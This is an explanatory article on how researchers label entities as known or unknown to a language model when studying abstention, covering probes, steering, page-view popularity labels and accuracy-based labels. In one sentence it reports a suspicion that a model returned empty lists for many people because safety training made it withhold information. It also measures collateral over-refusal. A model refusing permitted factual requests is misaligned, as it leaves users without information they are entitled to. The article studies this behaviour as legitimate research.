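# Labeling entities as known or unknown to a language model for abstention research

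## What it means for a language model to know an entity

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict what comes next. People use language models to answer factual questions, such as who directed a film or when an athlete was born. Some of these questions concern an entity (a named person, place, work or thing) about which the model has little or no information. The model may then hallucinate, which means it produces a fluent answer that is false or has no basis. Or it may abstain, which means it gives no substantive answer because it lacks the knowledge or doubts that the entity exists. *Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) counts four kinds of response as abstentions: explicit refusals, statements that the entity or premise is invalid, admissions of uncertainty and claims of inability. Refusing a harmful request is a different behavior with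 different causes.

Researchers want a model to abstain from questions about entities it does not know and answer questions about the rest. To measure whether it does, they must first label each entity as known or unknown. Each label applies to one model under one stated rule.

### One question, three players

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied Gemma 2, a family of small open models from Google, with questions like "When was the player LeBron James born?" They paired James with Wilson Brown, a made-up basketball player. Carl Baer, a center from Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, falls between these two because he was a real player but played only one game for the Youngstown Bears in the 1945–46 National Basketball League season.

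Suppose a model abstains when asked for the birth dates of James, Brown and Baer. For James this is a failure, since his birth date appears all over the web. For Brown it is the only good response, because there is no date to give. For Baer, the score depends on how the researcher labels players. He was a real man, born on February 26, 1918, so a researcher who labels every real player as known will count the abstention as an error, while one who labels players by fame will count it as a success. A researcher who first checks whether the model can produce the date might count it as either, depending on the model.

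### Five properties behind one word

*Defining Knowledge* (2024) argues that researchers use "knowledge" somewhat haphazardly when they write about language models. Under one common definition, from Petroni and colleagues (2019), a model knows a fact if it correctly completes a sentence such as "The capital of Germany is". But a model can complete one wording correctly and a paraphrase incorrectly. It can also name Inter Miami as Lionel Messi's team but fail to place him in Miami.

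The problem is worse for entities, because "known" can mean at least five things: that the entity exists, that it appeared in the training text, that the model recognizes its name, that the model can recall some facts about it, or that the model correctly answers the particular question being asked about it. Each of these can be true when the next is not.

A real song can be missing from a model's training text because it came out too late. Ferrando and colleagues collected 283 song titles released after their models' knowledge cutoff, the date at which the training text ends. They concede that some of these titles may still appear in the training text, so a release date after the cutoff does not guarantee that a title is absent from it.

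A model may not recognize a name even if the name appeared in its training text. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked it to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of their co-authors, it declined. Internal features that respond to unfamiliar names were active, and the features that accompany known answers were not. Batson's name was very probably in the training text, but a few mentions may not be enough for a model to learn to recognize a name. The kind of mention also matters, since a thousand passages about a player's scoring do little to teach a model his birthplace. *LMEnt* (2025), a suite of models with entity mentions traced through their training text, sorts questions by how many passages contain both the subject and the answer. Larger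 models mostly improve on pairs that appear together more often.

A model can recognize an entity's name far more reliably than it can recall facts about the entity. Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, asked four Polish models who various athletes were, 42 of them famous and 42 invented. The models' internal states separated the two groups almost perfectly at every model size. Yet the smallest model, at 1.5 billion parameters, got none of the 42 famous athletes fully right across five sampled answers. The grading was harsh. It made no allowance for answers cut off by the length limit, and many errors were invented titles attached to a correctly identified athlete. But 23 of the 42 still failed a softer standard, which required the right identity and sport and no major invented achievement in only three of the five answers. The small model therefore recognized the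 names but lacked dependable facts about the athletes, which does not mean it had no facts about them.

A model can know some facts about an entity without knowing the one needed to answer a question. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for a paper by the researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that other people wrote. The risk of a wrong answer also varies greatly with the kind of question. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports wrong-answer rates of 37–47% on founding years and less than 1% on capitals, since any plausible four-digit number can serve as a guess for a year.

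The five properties do not form a hierarchy in which the higher ones imply the lower ones. In *When the Text Is Silent*, Wang and Song (2026) asked three current commercial models whether they recognized 995 widely viewed public figures, and told them not to guess. The models recognized 93–99% of the figures and gave the right country for about 87% of those they recognized. Some of the misses concern people whose citizenship, birthplace and residence differ. But the same models also claimed to recognize 5–20% of synthetic names. A few of those names may belong to minor real people, because Wang and Song screened out only notable ones, but obscure namesakes probably do not explain a rate as high as 20%.

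A model's answers are an imperfect test of whether it knows an entity. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that a model might correctly guess an attribute of an entity it knows nothing about, or miss the attributes they asked for while knowing others. Che and Li asked about the same entities under a common name and a rare alias, such as the video game *Battlefield Play4Free* and its abbreviation BFP4F. Across 500 such pairs, accuracy was 11.2 percentage points higher with the common name. Strictly speaking, then, a model recognizes a name, and one entity may have several. *Before the Word* (2026) also cites a finding by Gekhman and colleagues that a model can hold more factual knowledge internally than it expresses in its output.

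### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and passes the list through a stack of layers. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 2,304 numbers per token and 26 layers. Each layer reads the list and adds to its numbers. This running list is called the residual stream. The numbers an input produces anywhere inside the model, including those in the residual stream, are called activations.

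Many studies of entities read the residual stream at the last token of the name, because early layers combine information from the whole name there. Brzezinka uses the last token of the whole prompt for his main results, because an invented name may be an odd string of letters, and that oddness alone could affect the activations at the name.

A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input. It usually multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability, for example that the entity is unknown. A pre-answer probe does this before the model generates any answer token. The weights are learned from labeled examples, so the labeling rule determines what "unknown" means in the probe's output.

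The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can also get a direction by subtraction. They average the activations over unknown entities, average them over known entities, and take the difference:

direction d = mean(activations for unknown) − mean(activations for known)

A sparse autoencoder offers a third way. It is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation vector as a sum of a few directions drawn from a large dictionary:

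x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + … + b

Here x is the activation vector, each d is a direction in the dictionary, b is a constant, and most of the coefficients a are zero for any input. A latent is one of these directions together with its coefficient. The autoencoder learns without known or unknown labels, which researchers use only when they choose a latent. To choose an unknown-entity latent, Ferrando and colleagues scored each latent by the share of unknown entities on which it was active minus the share of known entities on which it was active. They computed this score separately for players, films, cities and songs, and kept the latent whose lowest score across the four types was highest. They chose a known-entity latent the same way, with the subtraction reversed.

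Steering uses a direction to change what the model does. While the model runs, the researcher adds a multiple of the direction to the residual stream:

x_new = x + αd

The number α sets the steering strength. If α is large enough, steering with a direction associated with unknown entities can make a model decline a question about a basketball star that it would otherwise answer.

Studies often use both a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and a chat model, which has been trained further to act as an assistant and often to admit ignorance. Lindsey and colleagues show the difference with an unknown name, Michael Batkin. Without the chat format, Haiku continued a sentence about his sport with "Pickleball". When asked as an assistant, it apologized and replied that it could find no definite record of him. Ferrando and colleagues labeled their entities using the base model's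 answers and then steered the chat model, so their labels come from a different version of the model than the one whose abstentions they counted.

Most of these studies use AUROC to report how well a probe or latent separates known from unknown entities. AUROC is the probability that a random member of one class scores higher than a random member of the other. Suppose two unknown entities score 0.9 and 0.6, and two known ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The unknown entity scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 0.5 means the score does no better than guessing, and 1.0 means it separates the classes perfectly. Che and Li measured an AUROC of 0.874 for the published known-entity latent and 0.745 for the unknown-entity latent on 800 held-out entities.

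High values can arise by chance when the sample is small and the researcher picks the best of many layers. Brzezinka shuffled the labels on his 84 famous and invented athletes and repeated the whole search. One shuffle in twenty reached about 0.70 or more. His real results are far above that, but a 0.72 from a similar search would be very weak evidence.

### Scoring abstention against a label

In a hypothetical example, a steered model receives one question about each of 100 entities labeled unknown and 100 labeled known.

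| | Abstained | Answered | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Labeled unknown | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Labeled known | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Steering precision is the share of the steered model's abstentions that concern entities labeled unknown. Here it is 60 / (60 + 20), or 75%. The collateral refusal rate is the share of entities labeled known on which the steered model abstains. Here it is 20 / 100, or 20%.

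Both closely resemble measures in the wider literature on abstention. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey, lists abstention precision and an over-conservativeness score, the proportion of queries on which a model abstains when it should not. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses a "False-Unknown rate", the fraction of answerable questions that get "I don't know". *AbstentionBench* (2025) labels every question by whether abstention is appropriate, and uses precision to detect models that abstain too much. The raw abstention rate cannot detect this because, as *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) points out, it counts false and appropriate abstentions together, so a higher rate is not necessarily better.

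Precision depends on the mix of entities in the test, and the collateral refusal rate does not. Keep the model's behavior exactly as in the table but test it on only 20 unknown entities. It now abstains on 12 of them and still on 20 known ones, so precision drops to 12 / 32, or 37.5%, while collateral refusals stay at 20%. In general, if u is the share of test entities labeled unknown, r the abstention rate on them and c the collateral refusal rate, then

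steering precision = u·r / (u·r + (1 − u)·c)

Two studies with different values of u can report very different precision for the same model behavior. Precision also doesn't count the unknown entities on which a model fails to abstain. A model that abstains only once, on an unknown entity, has 100% precision, so studies should report r as well.

Steering precision also depends on how often the model abstains without steering, because it counts every abstention under steering, including those that would have happened anyway. In Che and Li's test on 400 unknown-entity questions, the chat model abstained on 33.0% without steering. Labeling errors put entities in the wrong rows of the table, which changes both metrics even though the model is the same.

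### The label enters twice

A steering study usually needs labels twice, first to find the direction and then to score the results. The fitting labels determine which activations go into which average, or which latent is selected. The scoring labels determine which row of the results table each entity counts toward. Ferrando and colleagues used one rule for both. They counted an entity as known if the base model got at least two of its attributes right and as unknown if the model got them all wrong, and they discarded the cases in between. They then used half the entities for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. Che and Li likewise fitted their own known–unknown directions on entities separate from the ones they scored. Separating the entities guards against a direction that merely fits particular names, but it can't correct a fault in the labeling rule, because the same rule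 labels both sets.

If the unknown examples are all invented and the known ones all famous, a direction fitted to those labels may partly encode how made-up a name looks. Brzezinka's data suggest that this happens. His probes distinguished obscure real athletes from invented ones with AUROCs of 0.82–0.91, although the models could presumably describe neither group. Faint familiarity with the real names may explain some of that result.

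The labels used to fit a direction can also follow a different rule from those used to score it, or there may be no fitting labels. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, built one direction from questions about invented and real entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia". They built others by contrasting words in the model's output vocabulary that tend to open a refusal or a cautious reply with words that open a confident answer. That method needs no entity labels, but scoring it does. Their harder test has 115 questions: 30 on obviously invented names, 30 on plausible fabrications, 25 on easy real facts, 20 on obscure real ones and 10 on real places that sound invented, like Vanuatu. The obscure group is meant to catch over-refusal, yet Galeone and colleagues describe it as facts the model may not know confidently. If the model doesn't know the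 capital of Nauru, abstaining is an error if the label depends on whether Nauru exists, but correct if it depends on whether the model can recall the answer.

Researchers use four kinds of label. Popularity labels sort entities by external measures of attention, such as Wikipedia page views, as a proxy for how much the training text contained about them. Accuracy labels are based on whether the model answers questions about an entity correctly, so they measure recall of the facts the researcher chose to ask about. Pre-answer probes predict the label from the model's activations before it answers, and often detect familiarity, meaning how strongly those activations indicate that the model has encountered the name before. Fictitious entities, which are invented for the test, are labeled unknown because no true facts about them exist.

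## Labels from popularity: page views, link counts and training-text counts

Researchers can label entities by popularity without running the model. This assumes that popular entities appeared more often in the training text than obscure ones, and that the model learned more about entities that appeared more often. Both assumptions hold on average, but they can fail for a particular model and a particular athlete.

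### From a name to a label

The first step is to match the name to a Wikipedia page. Many names refer to more than one entity, so it is safer to use Wikidata, a public database that gives every entity its own identification number. The city of Buffalo, New York, is Q40435 and the Buffalo Bills football team is Q221626, though people call both "Buffalo". Matching by title is quicker. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) matched about 99% of nearly 49,000 answer options to a page this way. It scored the rest as zero, so entities whose page was not found get the same score as entities that nobody looks up.

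Next, the researcher adds up the page's views over some period. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), a follow-up to his study of famous and invented athletes, used 12 months of views on Polish Wikipedia. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt, 2026) used nine and a half years of views. A long period reduces the effect of a single news story.

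The third step is to take the logarithm, because a few pages get enormous numbers of views and most get very few:

popularity = log₁₀(views + 1)

Taking the base-10 logarithm of page views plus 1 gives pages with 100, 10,000 and 1,000,000 views scores of about 2, 4 and 6. Adding 1 is necessary because zero has no logarithm. Using the logarithm matters for some correlations and for thresholds on the log scale, but it doesn't affect rankings because the pages stay in the same order.

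Finally, the researcher can set a single threshold and label the entities above it known and those below it unknown. Another way is to sort the entities into equal-sized bins, such as deciles, then label the top bins known and the bottom bins unknown, perhaps dropping the middle ones. Page views alone are no basis for choosing one cutoff over another. A decile also depends on the pool it came from, so a singer in the top decile of a list of Polish musicians might be in the middle of a worldwide list.

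### PopQA

The usual template for this procedure is PopQA, a dataset of 14,000 questions from *When Not to Trust Language Models* by Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022). They wanted to predict from the question alone whether a model would remember the answer, so that a system could look things up only when necessary. Their measure therefore could not depend on the answer. They also decided against counting names in the training text, because linking names to entities across billions of tokens takes a huge amount of computing or gives noisy counts, and OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text. They used page views instead, which were public and easy to fetch.

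To build PopQA, Mallen and colleagues sampled facts from Wikidata, each made up of a subject, a relation and an object, such as a film, "director" and the director's name. They wrote a question template for each of 16 relations and filled in the subjects. PopQA covers subjects with a wide range of popularity, whereas existing question sets mostly asked about famous ones.

They tested ten models, and the strongest was a version of GPT-3. The correlation between the log of a subject's page views and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for that model and roughly 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B, one of the smallest. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 got 19% right and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo got 16%, so extra size helped mainly with popular subjects. These models are long obsolete, so their scores don't show what current models know.

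Mallen and colleagues then picked a popularity threshold. The system fetched a Wikipedia passage before answering questions about entities below the threshold, and the model answered from memory about those above it. The threshold in effect labeled each entity as known or unknown to the model. Retrieving passages selectively improved performance on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3.

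In the same experiments, popularity barely affected accuracy on questions about which country something belongs to. Accuracy was high even for obscure subjects, probably because a name often reveals the country. Models also tended to answer questions about color with "red". These results expose a weakness in the label, since a correct answer about an entity with few page views may be only a guess.

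### Other counts

Page views measure what people read, but a model learns from what people wrote. Several other counts come closer to the writing.

Wikidata offers two counts that can serve as measures of popularity. The first is the number of sitelinks, which is roughly the number of Wikipedia language editions with an article about the entity. In Brzezinka's pilot on 336 real Polish entities, sitelinks and page views were interchangeable. The second is the number of statements, the separate facts that Wikidata records about the entity. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) uses this count. It measures how thoroughly editors have described an entity, which may not match how many people have heard of it.

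Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, built a graph of 432,562 facts about 100,015 entities. They scored each entity by its in-degree, the number of facts that point to it, and the United States scored highest. They compared in-degree with page views for 2024 and with how often each name appears in 200,000 English Wikipedia articles. ESPN, Dell Technologies and assembly language each had at least 15 facts pointing to them but appeared only once in the sampled articles.

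*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) combined seven counts: page views, sitelinks, linked entities, identifiers in other databases, page length, statements and references. It fitted the weights to results from 34 models and added further weights for the type of entity and the relations in the question. On held-out questions, the resulting difficulty score had a rank correlation of −0.403 with the models' scores. That is modest for so much information, but the score includes nothing about the model, so it cannot account for differences between the 34 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 685 billion parameters.

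A researcher who has the training text can count an entity's mentions directly. Mozafari and colleagues did this for OLMo, a family of models with public training text. They indexed 7.4 trillion tokens, which took 16 large computers a week, and counted how often each entity's name and unambiguous aliases appeared. For each of five types (people, places, organizations, art and products), they kept the 200 entities with the most mentions and the 200 with the fewest.

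Most developers keep their training text secret. Abdallah and colleagues therefore used something they could get from any open model, the probability it gives to the name itself. For a name of L tokens, they averaged the log-probability of each token given the ones before it:

name score = (1/L) × Σ log P(token | earlier tokens)

A model whose training text often mentions Marie de' Medici should give a high probability to "Medici" after "Marie de'". This probability was computed with 22 open models and compared with page views.

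| Page views compared with | Entities | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---:|
| Mentions in OLMo's training text (Mozafari and colleagues) | 2,000 most and least mentioned | 0.76 |
| The same | 1,000 most mentioned | 0.41 |
| The same | 1,000 least mentioned | 0.10 |
| Name score, mean of 22 models (Abdallah and colleagues) | Names of entities | 0.70 |
| Mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles (Zhang and colleagues) | 35,868 | 0.35 |
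| In-degree in a graph of facts (Zhang and colleagues) | 35,868 | 0.24 |

The 0.76 correlation overstates how well page views track mentions in OLMo's training text. Mozafari and colleagues chose their entities from the two ends of the scale, so page views could produce most of that correlation just by separating the two groups. Among the least-mentioned people the correlation is 0.003, and among the least-mentioned places it is slightly negative. Page views can separate the very famous from the very obscure, but they cannot rank obscure people by how often the training text mentions them. The low figures from Zhang and colleagues are partly explained by their small sample of text and their decision to drop every entity that scored zero on any of the three measures.

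The 0.70 is an average, and the correlation varied widely between models. Among Qwen2.5 models, it was 0.51 for the smallest and 0.85 for the largest (32 billion parameters). For Gemma 2, the family that Ferrando and colleagues steered, it was 0.62 at 2 billion parameters and 0.76 at 9 billion. Page views thus fit larger models better. Still, a high name score shows only that the name is likely as text. A name made of common words can score well even if the entity never appeared in the model's training text.

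### Counting the fact instead of the entity

*LMEnt* tested how well five counts predict its 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy on PopQA: the page views of the subject, the page views of the answer, and the numbers of training passages that mention the subject, the answer, and both. The number of passages that mention both tracked accuracy best, and the same pattern appeared in models trained on much more than Wikipedia. *LMEnt*'s models answered 66% of questions correctly when the subject and answer often appeared together, compared with 7.4% of all questions.

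Co-occurrence cannot replace page views as a label for an entity because each question about the entity has its own count. A player's name can appear often with his team in the training text and never with his birthplace. Computing the count also requires both the training text and the correct answer.

Counting an entity's mentions is difficult even when the training text is available. In *LMEnt*, a case-insensitive search for all of an entity's aliases did poorly, and the share of retrieved passages that were about the entity fell to 27% as more results were included. A case-sensitive search for the main name did better, at 84%. *LMEnt* kept the share above 97% by tagging mentions using Wikipedia's hyperlinks and software that links names to entities and works out what phrases like "the team" refer to. A popularity label based on string counts may therefore measure how common a word is rather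 than how often the text mentions the entity.

### One set of page views, several models

A popularity label is the same for every model, and Brzezinka's dataset shows how much of a drawback that is. He drew lists of Polish athletes, cities, writers and musicians from Wikidata and kept only those with an article in Polish Wikipedia. He identified each entity by its Wikidata number, which excluded pages that list several things with the same name. He took 300 entities from each of the four lists, 30 for each decile of page views, for a total of 1,200. He then added 240 invented names, 60 per category, of about the same length in tokens as the real ones.

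To compare popularity with accuracy, he tested four models on 24 real entities from each decile. Bielik-11B is a Polish model, and PLLuM-12B is an existing model further trained on Polish text. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-4-12B are multilingual models without a Polish focus. Each model answered a question such as "Who is this person?" in one Polish sentence, five times per entity, and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the answers strictly.

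Bielik-11B's share of correct answers rose steadily, from 6% in the lowest decile to 68% in the highest. PLLuM-12B reached 43% in the highest decile but was weak in the others, and Qwen3-14B reached only 16% in the highest. Gemma-4-12B was the only one of the four that ever declined to answer, and the grader counted many of its refusals as correct, so its raw scores are not a reliable measure of accuracy. On the questions it answered, its accuracy rose from 0% in the lowest decile to 25% in the highest.

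If a researcher labels the most popular tenth of entities as known, the label agrees with about two thirds of Bielik's answers and one sixth of Qwen's. Labeling the more popular half as known does worse. Qwen3-14B gave mostly correct answers for just 7 of the 240 real entities, so at least 113 of the 120 "known" labels contradict its answers. PLLuM-12B gave mostly correct answers for 25, so at least 95 labels contradict its answers. If steering made either model abstain on these mislabeled entities, the abstentions would count as collateral refusals, even though the model would otherwise have given mostly wrong answers.

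The percentages are rough because each decile has only 24 entities. A strict grader and a one-sentence limit may also understate a model's knowledge. But all four models were tested with the same entities, questions and grader, so these problems can't easily explain a gap as wide as 68% versus 16%. Verdicts from a second grader, GPT-5.2, matched about 90% of a sample of the originals and showed the same rise for Bielik. The most likely explanation is that Bielik was trained on far more Polish text. Its activations also track Polish page views more closely than Qwen's do.

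Larger models show a different mismatch. Giordano and Razniewski asked models to list every fact they could about an entity. They measured recall, the share of reference facts, drawn from Wikipedia and other web pages, that the model's list covered. They sorted entities into three groups by number of Wikidata statements and sampled 200 from each.

| Recall | Under 20 statements | 20–49 statements | 50 or more statements |
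|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |

For GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, recall rises with popularity, but most of the increase occurs in the most popular group, which contains 5% of the benchmark's entities. Llama 4 Scout's recall hardly changes with popularity, and its recall for the most popular entities is lower than the other two models' recall for the least popular.

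The reference collections average about 110 facts per entity, so 24% is roughly two dozen facts, some of them trivial. A researcher who labeled the bottom group unknown would mislabel many of its entities for GPT-5.4, partly because the group isn't very obscure. Every entity in the benchmark has at least ten Wikidata statements and a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters.

Low recall can also have a cause other than ignorance. In a separate test of 100 entities per category, GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of the people and for at most 16 entities in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made the model withhold information about people. The popularity counts in this section would not predict that behavior.

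### Where the label goes wrong

Language is the most obvious source of error. Page views come from one edition of Wikipedia, but the model may have learned mostly from text in another language. A mayor whom most Poles could name may have hardly any page views on English Wikipedia. Counts from Wikidata don't fully solve this. Robertson and colleagues point out that Wikidata covers languages and cultures unevenly and under-represents entities outside the English-speaking world. A low count may therefore reflect a gap in the database rather than an obscure entity.

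Page views can also produce wrong labels when they are counted after a model's knowledge cutoff. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting views in December 2024 to match OLMo's cutoff, and they give Greenland as an example of a place whose popularity can jump later. Brzezinka acknowledges that his 12 months of views came after his models' cutoffs. An athlete who became famous during those months would be labeled known despite being almost absent from the training text. When the developer publishes a cutoff date, researchers can avoid this error by ending the count there.

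Shared names are harder to deal with because page views belong to a page, but the model gets only a name. An obscure engineer called Robin Williams would have few page views but a name that almost any model recognizes, so the model might confidently describe the actor instead. Robertson and colleagues reduce the confusion by adding dates to people's names, as in "Robin Williams (1951–2014)", and the type of entity to other names. This makes the question clearer but also gives the model a hint that an ordinary user might leave out.

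Brzezinka's lowest decile includes short articles with no views, which page views cannot rank. He also notes that views rise with an article's length and the number of links to it, so they partly measure the state of Wikipedia's coverage.

### Why researchers still use it

The main reasons to use page views are practical. They take almost no resources to collect, whereas counting mentions in OLMo's training text took about 100 terabytes of storage. Such counts are also impossible for models whose training text is secret. Page views are available before anyone queries the model, so a working system can use them to decide whether to look something up.

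Page views are also useful in research because they don't depend on the model. Abdallah and colleagues chose them because they were comparing 22 models with different training texts, and labeling entities separately for each model would have given every model a different test. Page-view labels also stay the same when researchers change the wording of a question or the grader. Gemma-4-12B's accuracy, by contrast, changed a great deal depending on whether its refusals counted as correct answers.

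That independence matters much less to a researcher who is steering a single model and wants to know what that model can recall. Asking the model a few questions about each entity is a more direct way to find out.

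## Labels from the model's own answers

An accuracy label, which comes from the model's own answers, depends on which facts the researcher asks about, how many tries the model gets, and how the researcher treats cases where the model declines to answer.

### Two right or none

Steering studies of entities often reuse a dataset from Ferrando and colleagues, who took 34,734 entities of four types from Wikidata, along with several attributes for each type.

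| Type | Entities | Attributes |
|---|---:|---|
| Basketball players | 7,487 | Birthplace, birth date, teams |
| Films | 10,895 | Director, screenwriter, release date, genre, duration, cast |
| Cities | 7,904 | Country, population, elevation, coordinates |
| Songs | 8,448 | Artist, album, publication year, genre |

They turned each attribute into an unfinished sentence, such as "The movie 12 Angry Men was directed by", and had Gemma 2 complete it. A program then compared the completion with the value in Wikidata using fuzzy string matching, which allows small differences in spelling. This method suits names better than numbers, because 1957 and 1958 differ by only one character but are different years.

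They labeled an entity known if the model gave two or more correct attributes, unknown if it gave none, and discarded it if it gave exactly one. Leo Barnhorst, one of the players, is unknown to the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 under this rule, but the chat version of that model answers "Berlin, Germany" when asked for his birthplace.

Taking the labels from the base model is practical, even though the steering experiments use the chat model, because a base model continues the sentence and so nearly always produces a completion to check. A chat model may decline to answer. Ferrando and colleagues had to leave players out of a separate analysis that needed actual answers, because the chat version of Gemma 2B, an older model, refused almost every question about them.

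### How far guessing distorts the count

A small calculation shows how much lucky guesses could matter under this rule. Suppose every entity has four attributes and the model gets each one right with probability p. Suppose also that the attributes are independent, so that getting one right makes the others no more and no less likely to be right. Then:

P(none right) = (1 − p)⁴

P(exactly one right) = 4p(1 − p)³

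P(two or more right) = 1 − (1 − p)⁴ − 4p(1 − p)³

If the model knows nothing about an entity but guesses each attribute correctly with probability 0.2, the rule labels the entity known 18% of the time and unknown 41% of the time, and discards it 41% of the time. If the model does know the entity and recalls each attribute with probability 0.6, the rule labels it known 82% of the time and unknown 3% of the time, and discards it 15% of the time.

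With 10,000 entities of each kind, the expected counts are as follows.

| | Labeled known | Discarded | Labeled unknown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Model knows the entity | 8,208 | 1,536 | 256 |
| Model knows nothing about it | 1,808 | 4,096 | 4,096 |

Discarding entities with one correct attribute makes the unknown group more accurate but doesn't improve the known group. If the researcher had labeled these entities unknown instead, the model would have known about 18% of the unknown group. Discarding them cuts this to 6%. In the known group, 18% of the entities are still there only because the model guessed correctly.

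Discarding entities also changes the makeup of the test set. The original 20,000 entities were half known and half unknown, but 70% of the remaining ones are labeled known. The discarded entities are mostly borderline cases, where it is hardest for a model in ordinary use to determine whether to answer. A method that separates the remaining known and unknown entities well may therefore do worse on a natural mix of entities.

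The same rule is also stricter for some types than for others, because they have different numbers of attributes. With the same two probabilities, the errors would be:

| Type | Attributes | Unknown entity labeled known | Known entity labeled unknown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Players | 3 | 10% | 6% |
| Cities and songs | 4 | 18% | 3% |
| Films | 6 | 34% | 0.4% |

The model has to get two of six attributes right for a film but two of three for a player. Requiring a fixed proportion, such as half the attributes, would reduce this imbalance.

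The real error rates are surely different, because the attributes are neither independent nor equally easy to guess. Many directors write their own films, so one correct name can count as two correct answers. A model that confuses a song with another of the same title will probably get the artist, album and year wrong. In the extreme case, where the model gets either all of the attributes right or all of them wrong, the rule would label 20% of the unknown entities known, about the same as before, but 40% of the known ones unknown, up from 3%.

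Unequal difficulty has the opposite effect. A city's name often suggests its country but rarely its elevation. Suppose the model guesses the country correctly 70% of the time and each of the other three attributes about 3% of the time, which keeps the average at 0.2. The rule then labels only 7% of unknown cities as known, but it discards 66% of them. The 18% figure therefore illustrates the risk and is not an estimate of how many labels in the dataset are wrong.

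### Asking more than once

A single completion is weak evidence of whether a model knows a fact, because the answer can change with the examples in the prompt or between random samples. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, therefore asked PaLM 2-S, a now-obsolete Google base model, each question 170 times. The questions were made from Wikidata facts.

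They put each question into ten prompts, each starting with four randomly chosen solved examples. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, where the model picks the most probable token at every step, and 16 sampled answers, where it picks tokens partly at random. They then sorted the facts into four categories.

| Category | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of facts |
|---|---|---|---:|
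| HighlyKnown | All correct | Any result | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Some correct | Any result | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | None correct | Some correct | 17% |
| Unknown | None correct | None correct | 36% |

For example, the capital of Toledo District in Belize is labeled MaybeKnown because the model's greedy answer was correct (Punta Gorda) with some prompts and wrong (Belmopan) with others.

The number of answers per question greatly affects the labels. With a single greedy answer to each question, a researcher would have labeled at least 53% of these facts unknown, because the model's greedy answers are never correct for facts in the bottom two categories. With all 170 answers, 36% are labeled unknown.

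But more samples also make a lucky guess more likely. If each guess has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, 160 independent samples will include at least one correct answer 80% of the time. One of the WeaklyKnown facts is that Scott McGrew is a journalist. The model's other answers included film director, actor and musician. "Journalist" could reflect a faint memory of McGrew, or it could just be a common occupation that the model eventually guessed.

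To check the categories, Gekhman and colleagues fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller set of questions) and tested it on other questions. It answered at most 3.2% of the Unknown questions correctly, and between 6.5% and 17.2% of the WeaklyKnown ones, depending on the training. This order supports the categories but doesn't rule out guessing, because easily guessed questions remain so after fine-tuning. When they used fewer than ten prompts to label questions, the fine-tuned model answered more of the Unknown ones correctly, so some of those labels had been wrong.

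The paper also tested a method that takes less compute, in which the model is shown the true answer and asked whether it is correct. If the model gave "true" a low probability, the fact counted as unknown. When both methods marked the same share of facts as unknown, the fine-tuned model correctly answered many more of the facts marked by this method than of those marked by repeated questions. Repeated questions therefore identified unknown facts more accurately, at least for this one model.

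These categories also help explain the gap between base-model labels and chat-model tests. When Gekhman and colleagues stopped fine-tuning at the best point, accuracy on HighlyKnown questions was at least 95% regardless of the training examples, while accuracy on MaybeKnown questions ranged from 53% to 70%. When they trained far too long on Unknown facts, HighlyKnown accuracy fell to 56%. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), which reuses the categories with 20 prompts, reports that regular fine-tuning lowered accuracy on HighlyKnown facts to about 80%, about 13 points below where it started.

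A base model's label is thus fairly reliable for facts the model always gets right, but much less reliable for the rest. An entity that barely qualified as known, with two correct attributes out of four, may not be known to the chat model. Finding out how many of the Gemma labels are out of date would require asking the chat model the same questions.

Accuracy labels are also good enough to teach a model to abstain. In one experiment, half of the fine-tuning questions were Unknown, and Gekhman and colleagues replaced the answers to that half with "I don't know". The resulting model answered 59% of the test questions and got 62% of those right. A model trained on the original answers attempted every question and got 43% right.

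*How Much Knowledge Can You Pack into a LoRA Adapter* (2025) simplifies the scheme to three categories: facts that the model gets right with every prompt, with some prompts, or with none.

All of these categories apply to facts, so labeling an entity still requires a rule for combining several facts. Brzezinka avoids this by asking the model one broad question, such as who a person is, five times and taking the majority verdict. The label then depends less on the choice of attributes but more on how strictly the grader treats a partly correct description.

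### Facts a model holds but does not produce

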